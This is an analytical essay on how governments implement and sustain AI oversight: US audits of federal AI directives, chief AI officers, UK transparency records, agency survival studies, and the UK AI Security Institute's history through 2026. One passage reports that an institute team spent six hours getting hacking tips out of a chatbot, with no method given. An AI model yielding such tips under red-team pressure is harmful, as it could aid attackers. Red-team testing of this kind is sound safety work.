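President Trump's February 2019 order on AI leadership told agencies to support AI research, train workers and plan how they would regulate AI. His December 2020 order on trustworthy AI set nine principles for agencies' own use of AI and told them to publish inventories of the AI systems they use. The AI in Government Act, passed the same month, required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to write guidance on buying and using AI, and the Office of Personnel Management to create a job category for AI specialists.

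Lawrence and colleagues searched the three texts for every instruction that a public body "shall" do something, and recorded who had to act, what they had to produce and by when. They excluded one instruction whose deadline hadn't arrived, leaving 45. In October and November 2022 they looked for public evidence that each had been carried out. They counted late work, including a memorandum on regulating AI that OMB issued about 16 months after the deadline.

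| Requirements | Implemented | Unknown | Not implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI leadership order (23) | 9 | 13 | 1 |
| Trustworthy AI order (16) | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| AI in Government Act (6) | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| All requirements (45) | 12 | 26 | 7 |
| Those with a deadline (26) | 7 | 12 | 7 |
| Those without a deadline (19) | 5 | 14 | 0 |

Their headline result is that they could confirm fewer than 40% of the requirements. That is true but generous, since their detailed tables add up to 12 of 45, or 27%. (The main text gives the number as 11 in one place.)

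Of the seven requirements that nobody had carried out, four belonged to OMB or the personnel agency, whose work other agencies were waiting for. A fifth told agencies to publish plans for following OMB guidance that had not been issued. Most of these failures therefore began in the central agencies, not in the departments that prime ministers and presidents tend to blame when an instruction is not carried out.

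The act of Congress had the worst record of the three. It set four deadlines for named offices, and they missed all four. This shows that an office can fail to perform a legal duty, but four deadlines are too few to show that laws work less well than executive orders.

### Not done, or not visible

Lawrence and colleagues couldn't determine whether agencies had carried out 26 of the 45 requirements, the largest group in the table. If agencies had carried out all 26, they would have met 38 requirements, or 84%. If they had carried out none, they would have met 12, or 27%. The audit therefore shows that a member of the public could not find out whether the government had followed most of its AI directives.

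Much of the uncertainty comes from the wording. Many of the 19 requirements without a deadline told agencies to "consider" or "pursue" something but did not call for a document showing they had done so. None of the 19 was counted as "not implemented", because they set no date or specific target for an agency to miss. An agency that did the work thoroughly might also get no credit for it.

Lawrence and colleagues could count a requirement as "not implemented" if it had a deadline and they found no sign of the result, even though a confidential report might have existed.

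*Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reached a similar conclusion in 2023. GAO found that the job category still didn't exist and that OMB still hadn't issued its guidance. Because GAO can ask agencies for unpublished records, its findings show that at least these two tasks had not been done, rather than done without being made public.

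### What agencies left out of their inventories

The trustworthy AI order didn't make clear whether an agency that uses no AI had to publish an empty inventory, and such an agency might reasonably think it had nothing to publish. Lawrence and colleagues therefore calculated the share of missing inventories for several groups of agencies.

| Agencies and sub-agencies | Number examined | Without an inventory |
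|---|---|---|
| All that the order might cover | 220 | 168 (76%) |
| Those with more than 400 staff | 125 | 78 (62%) |
| Those already known to use or plan to use AI | 49 | 23 (47%) |

The last row is the fairest test because an earlier study had found AI projects at all 49 of these bodies by 2019. An empty list would therefore have been hard to defend, yet nearly half had published nothing.

The inventories that did appear had odd gaps. The Department of Homeland Security's inventory left out a system that one of its agencies, Customs and Border Protection, uses to match travellers' faces against photographs. The agency had published six privacy assessments of the system and built a website about it, so secrecy can't explain the omission. A likelier reason is that the people who compiled the inventory weren't in regular contact with the people who ran the system.

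The Department of Energy's inventory listed 45 uses of AI, all from three offices, and each office gave one person as the contact for everything on its list. Another office in the department had said in 2020 that it had more than 60 AI projects, but none appeared in the inventory. Some may have been research, which the order exempted. Lawrence and colleagues suspected that only the three offices listed had given someone the job of reporting.

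A published document can also be nearly worthless and still be counted as compliance in a simple tally. The leadership order required agencies with regulatory powers to publish plans for regulating AI by May 2021. Lawrence and colleagues had to estimate that this applied to 41 agencies, because the government hadn't published a list and the official they asked didn't answer. Five had posted a plan by November 2022. The Department of Energy wrote "None" in every section of its plan, while the Department of Health and Human Services listed 11 relevant laws, 10 obstacles and four planned actions.

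Lawrence and colleagues released their first findings in December 2022, and at least eight agencies then posted an inventory or an explanation. If they acted because of the criticism, much of the missing work can't have been very difficult, and the agencies only needed somebody to ask for it.

### Why agencies fell short

Lawrence and colleagues mostly blame a shortage of expertise, staff and committed leaders. They cite an estimate that in 2020 about 60% of new American PhDs in machine learning went into industry and less than 2% into government. They also blame vague drafting, which left each agency to decide what counted as AI and sometimes whether the order applied to it.

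They acknowledge that their evidence can't rule out other explanations. Trump signed the trustworthy AI order a month after losing an election, so agencies may have expected his successor to drop it. Some may have ignored it because AI seemed remote from their main work. Others had something to gain by complying. The weather and oceans agency supplied 36 of the 49 uses in the Commerce Department's inventory, and a long list may have helped it argue for more money.

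These explanations call for different remedies. More staff would help an agency that wants to comply but can't, but would do little for one that is waiting for the next president. The audit also has no comparison group. Agencies miss deadlines in other fields too, and Lawrence and colleagues knew of few similar studies that would show whether compliance with AI directives was worse.

### A blueprint with no force

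In October 2022 the White House science office published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, five non-binding principles covering safety, discrimination, privacy, explanation and access to a human alternative. A year later, Lage, Pruitt and Arnold (*Who Followed the Blueprint?*, 2024) began searching the public records of the 15 federal departments.

Five departments had mentioned the Blueprint by name. Twelve (80%) had done something that fitted at least one of its principles, but many had started before it was published. The Defense Department had AI principles in 2019, and the Energy Department published a guide to managing AI risks two months before the Blueprint came out. The Treasury appointed an official for responsible AI after the Blueprint, in December 2022, but did so under Trump's 2020 order.

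Lage and colleagues concluded that the Blueprint had little or no effect on departments in its first year. Their method could have missed some influence, because an official who borrows an idea from a voluntary document has no reason to record its source. By contrast, the Treasury made an appointment because of a binding order two years after it was signed, under a president from the other party.

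### An officer in every agency

OMB finally issued its guidance in March 2024, to carry out an executive order President Biden had signed the previous October. Each agency had 60 days to name a chief AI officer, who would oversee its use of AI, manage the risks and encourage innovation. Each of the 24 largest agencies also had to set up a governance board, and agencies had to publish compliance plans by late September.

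If an AI system affected people's rights or safety, the memorandum required the agency to carry out certain checks, such as testing the system in realistic conditions, or stop using it. The officer could waive a check but had to report the waiver to OMB.

Agencies complied much better than they had with the earlier orders. GAO found that agencies had fully implemented all 13 of the management and staffing requirements it examined, which were due by March 2024. Wang and colleagues checked government-wide duties using public information up to 20 October 2024. Of 35 large agencies, 33 had publicly named a chief AI officer, and 30 had published a compliance plan or a statement about their AI use. Smaller agencies did worse, and only 80 of all 266 agencies examined had publicly named an officer.

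Wang and colleagues compare the 86% of large agencies that published a plan in 2024 with the 12% of agencies that had published one under the leadership order. The improvement is probably real, but the comparison exaggerates it because the earlier group included several very small commissions. The comparison also can't show that the officers caused the improvement, because by 2024 ChatGPT had made AI a prominent political subject, the president was paying attention, and OMB had specified who had to publish what and where.

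### Ownership or a title

Naming an officer is not enough to establish ownership of AI safety policy. Wang and colleagues found that 89% of the officers they identified already had another senior job, most often as head of information technology or data. Only one agency had recruited somebody from outside government.

Money was also scarce. About two-thirds of agencies requested no specific funding for AI in their 2025 budgets. Excluding the Defense Department, which requested $435 million, the agencies that did ask sought an average of $270,000 to run the officer's operation. That would pay for a senior official and part of an assistant, assuming the official costs $200,000 a year with overheads. These figures are early, because agencies sent their requests to Congress in the same month that OMB issued the memorandum. An officer who already runs the technology department may also be able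 to pay for AI work from its budget.

That last possibility is the best argument for giving the title to someone who already has another job. A head of information technology usually has staff, a budget and some say over what the agency buys, all of which a newcomer would have to ask for. The head of information technology could also build AI checks into the agency's existing purchasing process, where they would probably last longer, as the American cities' improvements to existing letters did.

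However, the head of technology also has systems to deliver, and may be the official who can waive a safety test that would delay one. The memorandum made the same person responsible for encouraging AI and managing its risks, so the role itself contains a conflict between adoption and safety.

The compliance plans give little idea of how officers carried out the directives. Of the 42 plans Wang and colleagues read, 37 mentioned a governance body. Twenty-five described work on rules for generative AI, but only 14 mentioned safeguards for it, and nine explained how the safeguards worked. For most agencies, an outsider could confirm that an officer and a committee existed, but not whether either had ever refused anything.

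The two departments with the strongest signs of ownership set up AI offices before they were told to. The Defense Department formed its digital and AI office in 2022. Health and Human Services had an office for a chief AI officer by the end of 2020, according to Lage and colleagues, and later wrote the most detailed of the five regulatory plans. These departments may have created the offices because they already cared about AI, so a similar office in a reluctant agency might achieve much less. On this evidence, the 2024 memorandum gave most agencies a contact person and a document to publish, but full ownership remained rare.

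### What survived a change of president

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and OMB replaced the memorandum in April. The new version kept the chief AI officers, the governance boards and the compliance plans. It gave agencies a year to apply minimum checks, including testing before use, to "high-impact" AI. The White House now described the officers mainly as advocates for AI, which strengthens the part of their job that involves getting systems approved.

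*Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) compares what the two memoranda offered the public. The later memorandum kept the inventories, human oversight and the chance to appeal, but dropped the duties to tell people that an agency had used AI and to let them opt out. The inventories have now lasted through three administrations. This could be because Congress wrote them into law in December 2022, or because agencies are in the habit of compiling them every year.

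The loss of the duty to notify people matters for ownership because those who know that an AI system affected their benefits can complain if it made a mistake. Without notice, most of the pressure on a chief AI officer comes from OMB and from colleagues who want their systems approved.

GAO reported in 2025 that 11 agencies listed 571 AI uses in their inventories in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. The increase is hard to interpret because the agencies may have adopted more AI or become better at listing what they had. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* notes that the scale and pace of adoption still vary significantly across agencies.

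Neither memorandum covers the grants that agencies give to states, cities and universities. Bateyko and Levy (2025), in *One Bad NOFO?*, collected 40,514 notices advertising federal grants between 2009 and 2024, excluding defence and intelligence. They found 407 that funded AI or encouraged applicants to use it, but only nine grant programmes that set conditions or judging criteria specific to AI. The housing department had paid for security cameras to reduce crime, and some local officials used them with facial recognition to watch their tenants. This broke no rule, and the department banned automated surveillance only in later grants. A chief AI officer could have controlled all of the department's own systems without learning about the cameras.

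Stanford HAI's *Inside Trump's Ambitious AI Action Plan* found that many provisions of the 2025 plan lacked clear timelines, responsible agencies and funding, an omission also present in earlier federal policy. A future auditor would have to record the status of many of these provisions as unknown. By contrast, North Carolina's AI roadmap, published in July 2026, gives every recommendation an owner and a date. Anyone can therefore check in 2027 whether the named owners have acted, although Gaikwad and colleagues note that the protections the roadmap promises to people affected by the state's own AI are still mostly advisory.

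### Divided responsibility in Britain

The National Audit Office, which audits British central government for Parliament, surveyed 87 public bodies in autumn 2023. Thirty-two of them (37%) used AI, usually for one or two purposes. At the time, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology was responsible for overall AI policy, while the Cabinet Office led on its use in the public sector. The auditors warned in March 2024 that the two departments' draft strategy needed clear accountability, funding and measures of progress.

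Ministers tried to solve the problem later that year by moving the Cabinet Office's digital teams into DSIT. In March 2025 the Public Accounts Committee questioned whether DSIT had the authority and resources to change how other departments worked. Sixteen months later the government broke up DSIT and returned responsibility for AI adoption to the Cabinet Office. Officials can transfer a recommendation to another department, but that department made no commitment to the committee and has its own priorities.

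Britain's nearest equivalent to the American inventories is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Since February 2024 central departments have had to publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or deals with the public directly. Departments must state on the form what the tool does, what data it uses and who its senior responsible owner is, so a complete set of records would largely show who owns AI safety inside departments.

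By January 2025 there were only 33 records, and the committee criticised the slow progress. The compliance rate could not be calculated, because nobody had published the number of tools that needed a record. If the 32 bodies that used AI in 2023 had two qualifying tools each, 33 records would cover about half of them. With ten each, they would cover about a tenth. A department with no record might have no qualifying tools, might be using an exemption, or might not have started. Lawrence and colleagues had the same problem with American agencies. They proposed that the rule define what it means when a department publishes nothing, for example by requiring departments with no qualifying tools to publish a signed statement saying so. This would work in Britain too.

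A British committee can question a department's accounting officer, who is responsible for the department's spending on AI. But no equivalent official is responsible for AI across all departments, a gap the National Audit Office described.

### Systems that keep acting after approval

Most of these directives assume that an agency examines an AI system, approves it and then uses it. That assumption fits AI agents badly, because an agent carries out a task in several steps, often by operating other software, and may do things that nobody specifically approved.

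Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, asked six German officials how their organisations supervise digital projects. The officials worked for three federal agencies, two state agencies and one city. They described separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, some of which could veto a project. Project teams consulted these units when something changed, such as the data a system used, and supervision largely stopped once the system was running. Oversight was well established only where a law required it, and just one official knew of a body in their organisation with formal authority over AI.

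Some officials said they had cut back projects before showing them to the compliance units, to avoid a fight. A safety office that counts only its refusals would never notice these cuts. They may be good if the missing features were dangerous, and bad if staff dropped something useful or hid the part that most needed checking. The officials said projects went better when compliance specialists joined the team from the start.

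The interviews covered only six people, all of whom had taken an AI course that one of the researchers coordinated, so they probably knew more about the subject than most of their colleagues. German administrative law also differs from British law. The interviews are useful for showing how oversight can fail, but not how often it does.

Schmitz and colleagues recommend moving much of the daily supervision to the departments that use the agents, with some central coordination. Suppose a welfare department's agent answers claimants' questions and updates their records, taking 2,000 actions a day. An official who spent one minute checking each action would need more than 33 hours. Checking one in every hundred would take 20 minutes, but only somebody who knows the benefit rules could spot a mistake, and that person is more likely to work in a benefits office than for a chief AI officer. The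 German officials said that such staff already had heavy workloads and tended to see new supervisory duties as a burden. Managers who want these checks done every day will have to reduce the staff's other work by the same amount of time.

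## Records of how long public bodies and programmes last

A public body can own a policy only while it exists, and estimates of how long US agencies last depend on how researchers count them. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the American political scientist Herbert Kaufman suggested that closure was a remote danger. Of the 421 US agencies he examined from 1923 and 1973, only 27 had ended. If his figures were right, a president who wanted an AI safety programme to last would mainly need to get an agency created, but researchers who have since counted differently have found that agencies close far more often.

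### Counting the agencies that closed

Lewis pointed out in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) that Kaufman missed every agency the government created after 1923 and closed before 1973. Suppose a government created 100 agencies in 1930 and closed 60 of them by 1960. A comparison of the 1923 and 1973 lists would show 40 durable agencies and no closures. Kaufman also looked only at agencies inside executive departments, which may be safer than independent ones.

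Lewis used the federal government's manual to list 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had ended. He gave this as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%, which is also the figure in *Bureaucratic Deaths*, The Wilson Quarterly's summary of his work.

Even the corrected percentage is a poor guide to how long an agency lasts, because some of the 426 had existed for 50 years and others for only one or two. A survival curve solves this problem by showing the share of bodies that still exist at each age.

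Suppose researchers follow ten bodies. Two close at age three, so the survival curve falls to 80%. Two others are only five years old when the records stop. How long they will last is unknown, so they leave the count at age five without being counted as closures. Three of the remaining six close at age eight. This halves the curve from 80% to 40%. Simply counting five closures among ten bodies would put survival to age eight at 50%, because it treats the two bodies last observed at age five as if they had survived to age eight.

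Researchers usually compare the hazard, which is the risk that a body that has lasted until a given year will close in that year. The agencies Lewis studied had 251 endings over a combined 6,477 years, or about 3.9% a year. If the risk were the same at every age, about 67% of agencies would survive for ten years and 45% for 20. These estimates are rough because Daniel Carpenter, another political scientist, found that the risk rises and falls as agencies age.

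### What protected American agencies

An agency that Congress had created by law was about half as likely to end in any year as one that the president had created. A president needs Congress to close an agency created by law, but can close the other kind alone. Lewis added that agencies created by law find it easier to win support on the committees that control their powers and money.

Halving an agency's yearly risk of closure makes a large difference over time. If agencies created by the president have an 8% risk of closure each year and those created by law have a 4% risk, 43% of the first group and 66% of the second will last ten years. After 20 years, the figures are 19% and 44%.

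The law may not be the only reason that agencies created by Congress last longer. An agency that Congress approves probably has more supporters than one that a president sets up alone, and those supporters might have protected it even without the law. Lewis had no measure of how popular each agency was when it started.

Having its own line in the budget, one outward sign of ownership, made no clear difference to how long an agency survived. Agencies designed to be temporary had a yearly risk of ending more than three times that of other agencies. Government AI taskforces are usually designed to be temporary.

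The yearly risk of closure was also about 67% higher when the president came from a different party from the one in office when the agency began. It was about twice as high when one party held both the White House and Congress, since an agency's defenders then had less power to block a closure. The risk was highest when control of both the White House and Congress had passed from one party to the other. Lewis put the combined increase at 236%, apparently by adding up the separate percentages. Effects multiply in this kind of model, so his coefficients imply a risk nearly five times as high.

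The effect is smaller than it sounds for a well-protected agency, because its yearly risk of termination is already low. Lewis calculated that after a complete change of party control, an agency created by law was about 20% less likely to survive ten years.

A programme can also end while the agency that runs it carries on, so a long-lived department does not guarantee that an AI safety programme inside it will last. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) found that federal programmes were often closed or restructured and that their budgets changed considerably. It argued that Congress is most likely to cut, change or end a programme when its party make-up is very different from that of the Congress that passed it.

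### British bodies and changes of government

In Britain one party usually controls both the government and the House of Commons. If Lewis's results applied there, public bodies would be at risk of abolition after every election that changed the governing party.

Greasley and Hanretty (2014), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, tested this with 723 arm's-length bodies that existed at some point between 1985 and 2008. Of these, 420 ended, at a median age of ten years. The rate was about 7.4% a year, nearly twice the American rate. At 7.4% a year, fewer than half of the bodies would last ten years. But the British and American figures cover different things, because Greasley and Hanretty counted mergers and splits as endings, whereas Lewis did not count an agency as ended if it moved intact to a new parent. Greasley and Hanretty also included many advisory committees,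 which Lewis left out.

Legal form and purpose mattered most in the British data. Regulators were about half as likely to end in a given year as bodies that represented consumers or other groups. Executive bodies, which have staff and do substantial work, were about half as likely to end as advisory ones. These effects multiply, so if an advisory body for consumers has a 10% yearly risk of ending, an executive regulator would have a risk of about 2.7%. About 35% of such advisory bodies would last ten years, compared with 76% of the regulators.

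Advisory bodies are easy to close because they have few staff and ministers can turn them into committees inside a department. According to the Institute for Government, the number of advisory bodies fell from 500 in 2010 to just over 100 in 2022. O'Leary (2015) studied the coalition government's 2010 plan to cut public bodies and found that advisory bodies were five times as likely as others to be listed for abolition or merger.

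Greasley and Hanretty expected governments to be more likely to close bodies founded by governments with very different politics. They found no such effect, though right-wing governments closed more bodies, regardless of which government had founded them, when public debt was low or moderate. The model is only modestly good at prediction. It correctly predicts which of two bodies will last longer about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

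*The Politics of Agency Death* (James, Petrovsky and colleagues, 2015) found that politics did affect whether executive agencies survived. Greasley and Hanretty excluded these agencies because they deliver services under closer ministerial control. Ministers tried to make their mark by ending agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that got a lot of media attention. Meeting its targets didn't affect an agency's chances of survival, and the replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced.

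| Study | Bodies | Political change | Effect on the risk of ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | 426 US agencies, 1946–1997 | President from a different party | About 67% higher |
| Greasley and Hanretty | 723 British arm's-length bodies, 1985–2008 | Government further to the left or right than the founding one | None detected |
| James and colleagues | British executive agencies, 1989–2012 | New ministers | Higher for agencies that earlier ministers created |
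| O'Leary | British public bodies in 2010 | Political turnover | No significant effect on being listed for closure or merger |
| *The Politics of Structural Reform* | 142 Norwegian agencies, 1980–2014 | Change of government | Much higher |

The last row comes from *The Politics of Structural Reform*, a University of Oslo thesis. Coalitions usually govern Norway, so the thesis's result suggests that a change of government can put public bodies at risk even where several parties share power.

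The British results are easier to reconcile than they look. Greasley and Hanretty measured the distance between two governments on a left-right scale, where two ministers from the same party can be almost identical. The second minister may still want a new agency with a new name, because ministers get little credit for running a predecessor's agency well. If so, an AI safety body is in danger after every reshuffle, even if the parties agree about AI.

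Good test results may not protect a government team that tests AI models. James and colleagues found that agencies which depended less on money voted by Parliament had some protection, but such a team has few obvious ways to earn an income. It could charge AI companies for tests, but it would then depend on the companies it tests.

None of these studies covers a body quite like the AI Security Institute. Lewis excluded research institutions, and the British studies covered organisations with a recognised status of their own. The institute has been a unit inside a department. Ministers can close or merge such units without going to Parliament, and nobody keeps a full list of them, so their true closure rate is probably higher than any of the figures here.

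### Protecting a body from the next government

Terry Moe, an American political scientist, argued in 1989 that politicians design public bodies knowing that their opponents will eventually hold power and be able to direct those bodies. So while in office, they insulate the body from their successors, for example by giving its board members fixed terms or writing its duties into law. Other scholars explained the same behaviour more favourably, arguing that politicians limit their own power so that investors and the public will believe their promises.

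Lewis saw a difficulty with both versions. Insulation works only if the body survives, and a new government that can't give a body orders may be able to abolish it. He therefore thought detailed laws, required procedures or protected budgets might bind a later government better than the body's structure does.

British regulators last longer than most public bodies, although the difficulty should be worse in Britain because a government with a majority can repeal almost any law. Greasley and Hanretty argue that this is because closing a regulator damages a government's reputation, since companies and the public may take the closure as a sign that the government is going back on a commitment. Regulators build up a record of decisions over the years, and a replacement has to start without one.

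Labour set up the Food Standards Agency in 2000 after a decade of food scares, when the same ministry had been responsible for promoting farming and for keeping food safe. The agency soon showed its independence by refusing to back ministers' claims that organic food was healthier. After the 2010 election, newspapers reported that the coalition was thinking of abolishing it. The government kept the agency but took away its responsibility for food labelling, where it had argued against retailers' interests, and for checking that food matched its label. When horse meat turned up in beef ready meals, the National Audit Office and the chair of the relevant parliamentary committee linked the scandal to those changes.

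Insulating a public body from political control has drawbacks for elected leaders, including those who wanted it insulated. Margaret Thatcher's government passed the law that created the Independent Television Commission, which awarded broadcasting licences. In 1991 the commission refused a licence to an existing broadcaster. Thatcher wrote to the broadcaster's chairman that she was "heartbroken", and painfully aware that she had been responsible for the legislation.

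The loss of political control from insulating agencies also grows over time. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, asked what happens to a president's control if the agencies that last longest are also the hardest to direct. If a government starts with 100 insulated agencies, which have a 3% yearly risk of closure, and 100 ordinary ones with a 6% risk, about 54 of the insulated agencies and 29 of the ordinary ones will remain after 20 years. The insulated share rises from half to almost two-thirds without anyone deciding that voters should have less control.

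For AI safety, the bigger drawback may be slowness to adapt. A law that lists the dangers a body must test for protects those tests from a hostile minister. But it also obliges the body to keep running them when they are no longer very informative, and may leave it without the power to investigate dangers that legislators didn't foresee. Founders could avoid some of this by setting out in law that the body exists, what information it can demand and when it must report, while letting its staff choose the tests. This would give up some protection, because a hostile minister could appoint a director who chooses easy tests.

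Carpenter and Lewis, in *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004), described another source of protection that needs no special design. Politicians have a reason to tolerate a disappointing agency for a while in case it improves, because closing it is irreversible and a replacement takes money and effort to build. A small AI unit gets less of this protection than a large regulator because less is lost by closing it.

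### The cost of moving a body

A new government can also move a body to another department, or merge the body's department with another one. British officials call these machinery of government changes, and a prime minister can order most of them without asking Parliament.

The Institute for Government's *Making and Breaking Whitehall Departments* (2010), written with help from the London School of Economics, described the power to make and break departments as one of the strongest a prime minister has. Hillman's *DSIT's demise need not be a disaster* (2026) recalls the report's verdict that these changes are often announced at very short notice, "usually poorly managed" and "always costly".

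Some costs, such as new computer systems and office moves, appear in a department's accounts. Lost working time doesn't, so its cost has to be estimated from how much time people lost and for how long. To take an example with invented figures, suppose a merger affects 2,000 staff, and each of them spends four hours a week for six months on new reporting lines, new systems and applying for their own jobs. They lose 208,000 hours, or about 130 years of work at 1,600 hours a year. If a year of work costs £70,000, the loss is about £9 million. At one hour a week, it would be a little over £2 million. The estimate depends mostly on the number of hours, which is the figure people are most likely to guess.

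A calculation like this also gives every hour equal weight. An AI testing team that spends two months without a settled budget may miss the short period when a company lets outsiders examine a model before release. The lost wages would be small, but the team could not run the pre-release test later.

The Institute for Government's *Reshaping government* argued that rushed changes to departments often achieve little beyond disruption and high costs. It cited the creation of the Department for Work and Pensions in 2001, which had a clear business need, as a change that worked. The institute wanted prime ministers to publish a costed business case and Parliament to vote on large changes. It suggested that shared budgets, goals and teams could often get departments to cooperate without moving staff. Similar problems arise when ministers close smaller bodies. The institute's *Why abolishing public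 bodies often goes wrong* noted that the government had abolished hundreds of public bodies in a decade but gave ministers and staff little guidance on how to do it.

Hillman, a former adviser to a universities minister, is less worried about structure. He agrees that mergers take years to settle, and that the government closed the technology department in 2026 just as it was getting established. But he recalls that science did fairly well inside the business department from 2009 to 2023, partly because a large department has more influence in cabinet. He thinks the ability of the ministers, and whether the Treasury and No 10 listen to them, matters more than which department they run. This is one person's opinion, though it fits what happened to English policy on rough sleeping, which suffered in a department too weak to win arguments with bigger ones.

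### Four things that can survive

Counts of how many public bodies have ended depend on what the researcher treats as an ending. The US government closed the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995 but gave its remaining work to a new transport board. Congress closed the Bureau of Mines the same year, and most of the bureau's work stopped. A simple count of closures would treat the two cases alike.

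| What survives | How an outsider can tell | A case where it went a different way from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| The body | The same organisation keeps its staff, budget and legal position | The Apple and Pear Research Council closed in 2003, and another council took over its work |
| The name | The title stays the same | The US Social Security Administration kept its name when it left its parent department and took on new duties |
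| The function | Somebody still does the work | A new commission took over from Britain's lottery regulator after the regulator's head resigned |
| The influence | Other people still change their decisions because of the work | The Food Standards Agency kept its name and its safety work, but lost its say over labelling |

For AI safety, a body's function and influence matter more than whether the body or its name survives. If a government closed its testing body and a larger regulator took over the staff, the tests and the right to stop a purchase, the public might lose very little, even though the record would list the body as closed. The record would list it as still operating if the government kept it but let departments ignore its reports.

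Survival can be a sign that a body has lost its influence. Greasley and Hanretty suggested that changes of government don't lead to more closures in Britain partly because arm's-length bodies adjust to what the new ministers want. A body that drops its most awkward work whenever a minister complains could last for decades.

A researcher can read official lists, budgets and published reports to check whether a body, its name and its function have survived. Measuring the body's influence takes more work. For an AI testing body, the researcher would need to know how many of its reports found a serious problem, and how many of those led a department to delay, change or cancel a system. A fall in the second number could mean that the models had become safer or that departments had stopped listening, so the researcher would also have to read the reports that led to no action.

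## The British AI Security Institute under three prime ministers

The AI Security Institute (AISI) began under Rishi Sunak, continued under Keir Starmer and moved to the centre of government under Andy Burnham. Between 2023 and 2026 it had four names, two hosts and at least four responsible ministers. Its survival alone is unremarkable, because at the 7.4% yearly closure rate that Greasley and Hanretty found among British arm's-length bodies, 79% would last three years (0.926³), and at twice that rate 62% would. But AISI also grew, while many earlier special units lost influence once a prime minister's attention moved elsewhere.

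| Period | Host | Leaders and reporting line | Responsible minister | Money and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taskforce, April to November 2023 | Technology department (DSIT) | Ian Hogarth, the chair, reported to Sunak | Technology secretary | £100 million to start |
| Institute under Sunak, November 2023 to July 2024 | DSIT | Hogarth stayed as chair | Michelle Donelan | The taskforce's researchers, and a conditional promise to hold funding at its 2024–25 level |
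| Under Starmer, July 2024 to July 2026 | DSIT | From August 2025 the chief technology officer also advised Starmer and reported to him | Peter Kyle, then Liz Kendall | £360 million in government backing and about 100 staff by May 2026 |
| Under Burnham, from July 2026 | Cabinet Office | Two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell | Kanishka Narayan | Another £120 million, and more than 100 technical experts |

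### A taskforce with an outside chair

Sunak created DSIT early in 2023 and added an AI taskforce that April. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) described the taskforce as a government start-up that aimed to build the first team inside a G7 government able to evaluate frontier AI risks. Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June. He reported to Sunak, but the taskforce belonged to DSIT.

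Hogarth had been an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined, to avoid a conflict of interest, according to a New York Times article that The Indian Express carried in May 2026. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, according to the article, could soon be worth $900 billion. Few investors would give up a gain like that, so a government that wants outside chairs who know the industry will have a short list of candidates.

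The taskforce originally did safety research, looked for new uses of AI in public services and tried to strengthen Britain's own AI capabilities. When it became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it kept only the safety work, and the other two jobs stayed in DSIT as ordinary policy functions. The staff who tested AI therefore no longer had to promote it, though they still shared a minister and a permanent secretary with the staff who did.

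DSIT, the institute's own department, had recently set up a Central AI Risk Function, and AISI was also to supply it with current information about what advanced models could do. Hogarth stayed on, and the government said it would recruit a chief executive.

### Labour keeps the institute and renames it

Labour won the general election of July 2024, eight months after Sunak announced the institute. James and colleagues found that British ministers tended to end agencies that earlier ministers had created. Kyle, the new technology secretary, kept this one but renamed it the AI Security Institute, announcing the change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025.

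DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse images. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work wouldn't change, and Hogarth said it had focused on security from the start.

In 2023, No 10 and DSIT promised that the institute would explore everything from bias and misinformation to people losing control of AI completely. The 2025 announcement ruled out work on bias and didn't include loss of control among its examples. Work on loss of control evidently continued, because AISI's directors wrote to Burnham about it 21 months later.

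AISI gained new partners when it was renamed. It set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, and it was to work with the defence ministry's science organisation and build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre. These partnerships were probably the most useful thing Kyle did for AISI's survival, because few departments had depended on its results before, and now these bodies would also lose something if it closed.

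On the same day, Kyle announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. A separate government unit had negotiated it, but Kyle was now answerable both for testing Anthropic's models and for attracting the company's help.

### A technical chief in No 10

Starmer appointed Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, as his AI adviser in August 2025, 13 months after he took office. *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025) said she would report directly to Starmer and the technology secretary and divide her time between No 10 and AISI.

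Leung's appointment to No 10 partly restored the direct line to the prime minister that Hogarth had had under Sunak. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a well-informed adviser discourages officials by overruling them. Her appointment avoided this problem because she was one of those officials and presumably wanted much the same things. But it halved her time at the institute, and her job in No 10 concerned economic growth at least as much as safety.

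By May 2026, AISI had about 100 employees from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Staff below senior leadership could earn up to £145,000 a year, and many employees had turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages to work there. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, had come from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Hogarth was still chair.

The Indian Express reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. One team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, and shared its findings so the company could fix the problem. But companies didn't tell AISI how they had trained their models. The institute also kept much of its research private, so outsiders had no good way to count how often its findings changed a decision.

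### Burnham abolishes the technology department

Burnham became prime minister in July 2026 and broke up DSIT almost immediately. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). The Government Digital Service went to the culture department, which regained "Digital" in its name. AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector and AISI went to the Cabinet Office. Narayan, until then a junior minister, became the first AI minister to attend cabinet (Stanciuc, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister*).

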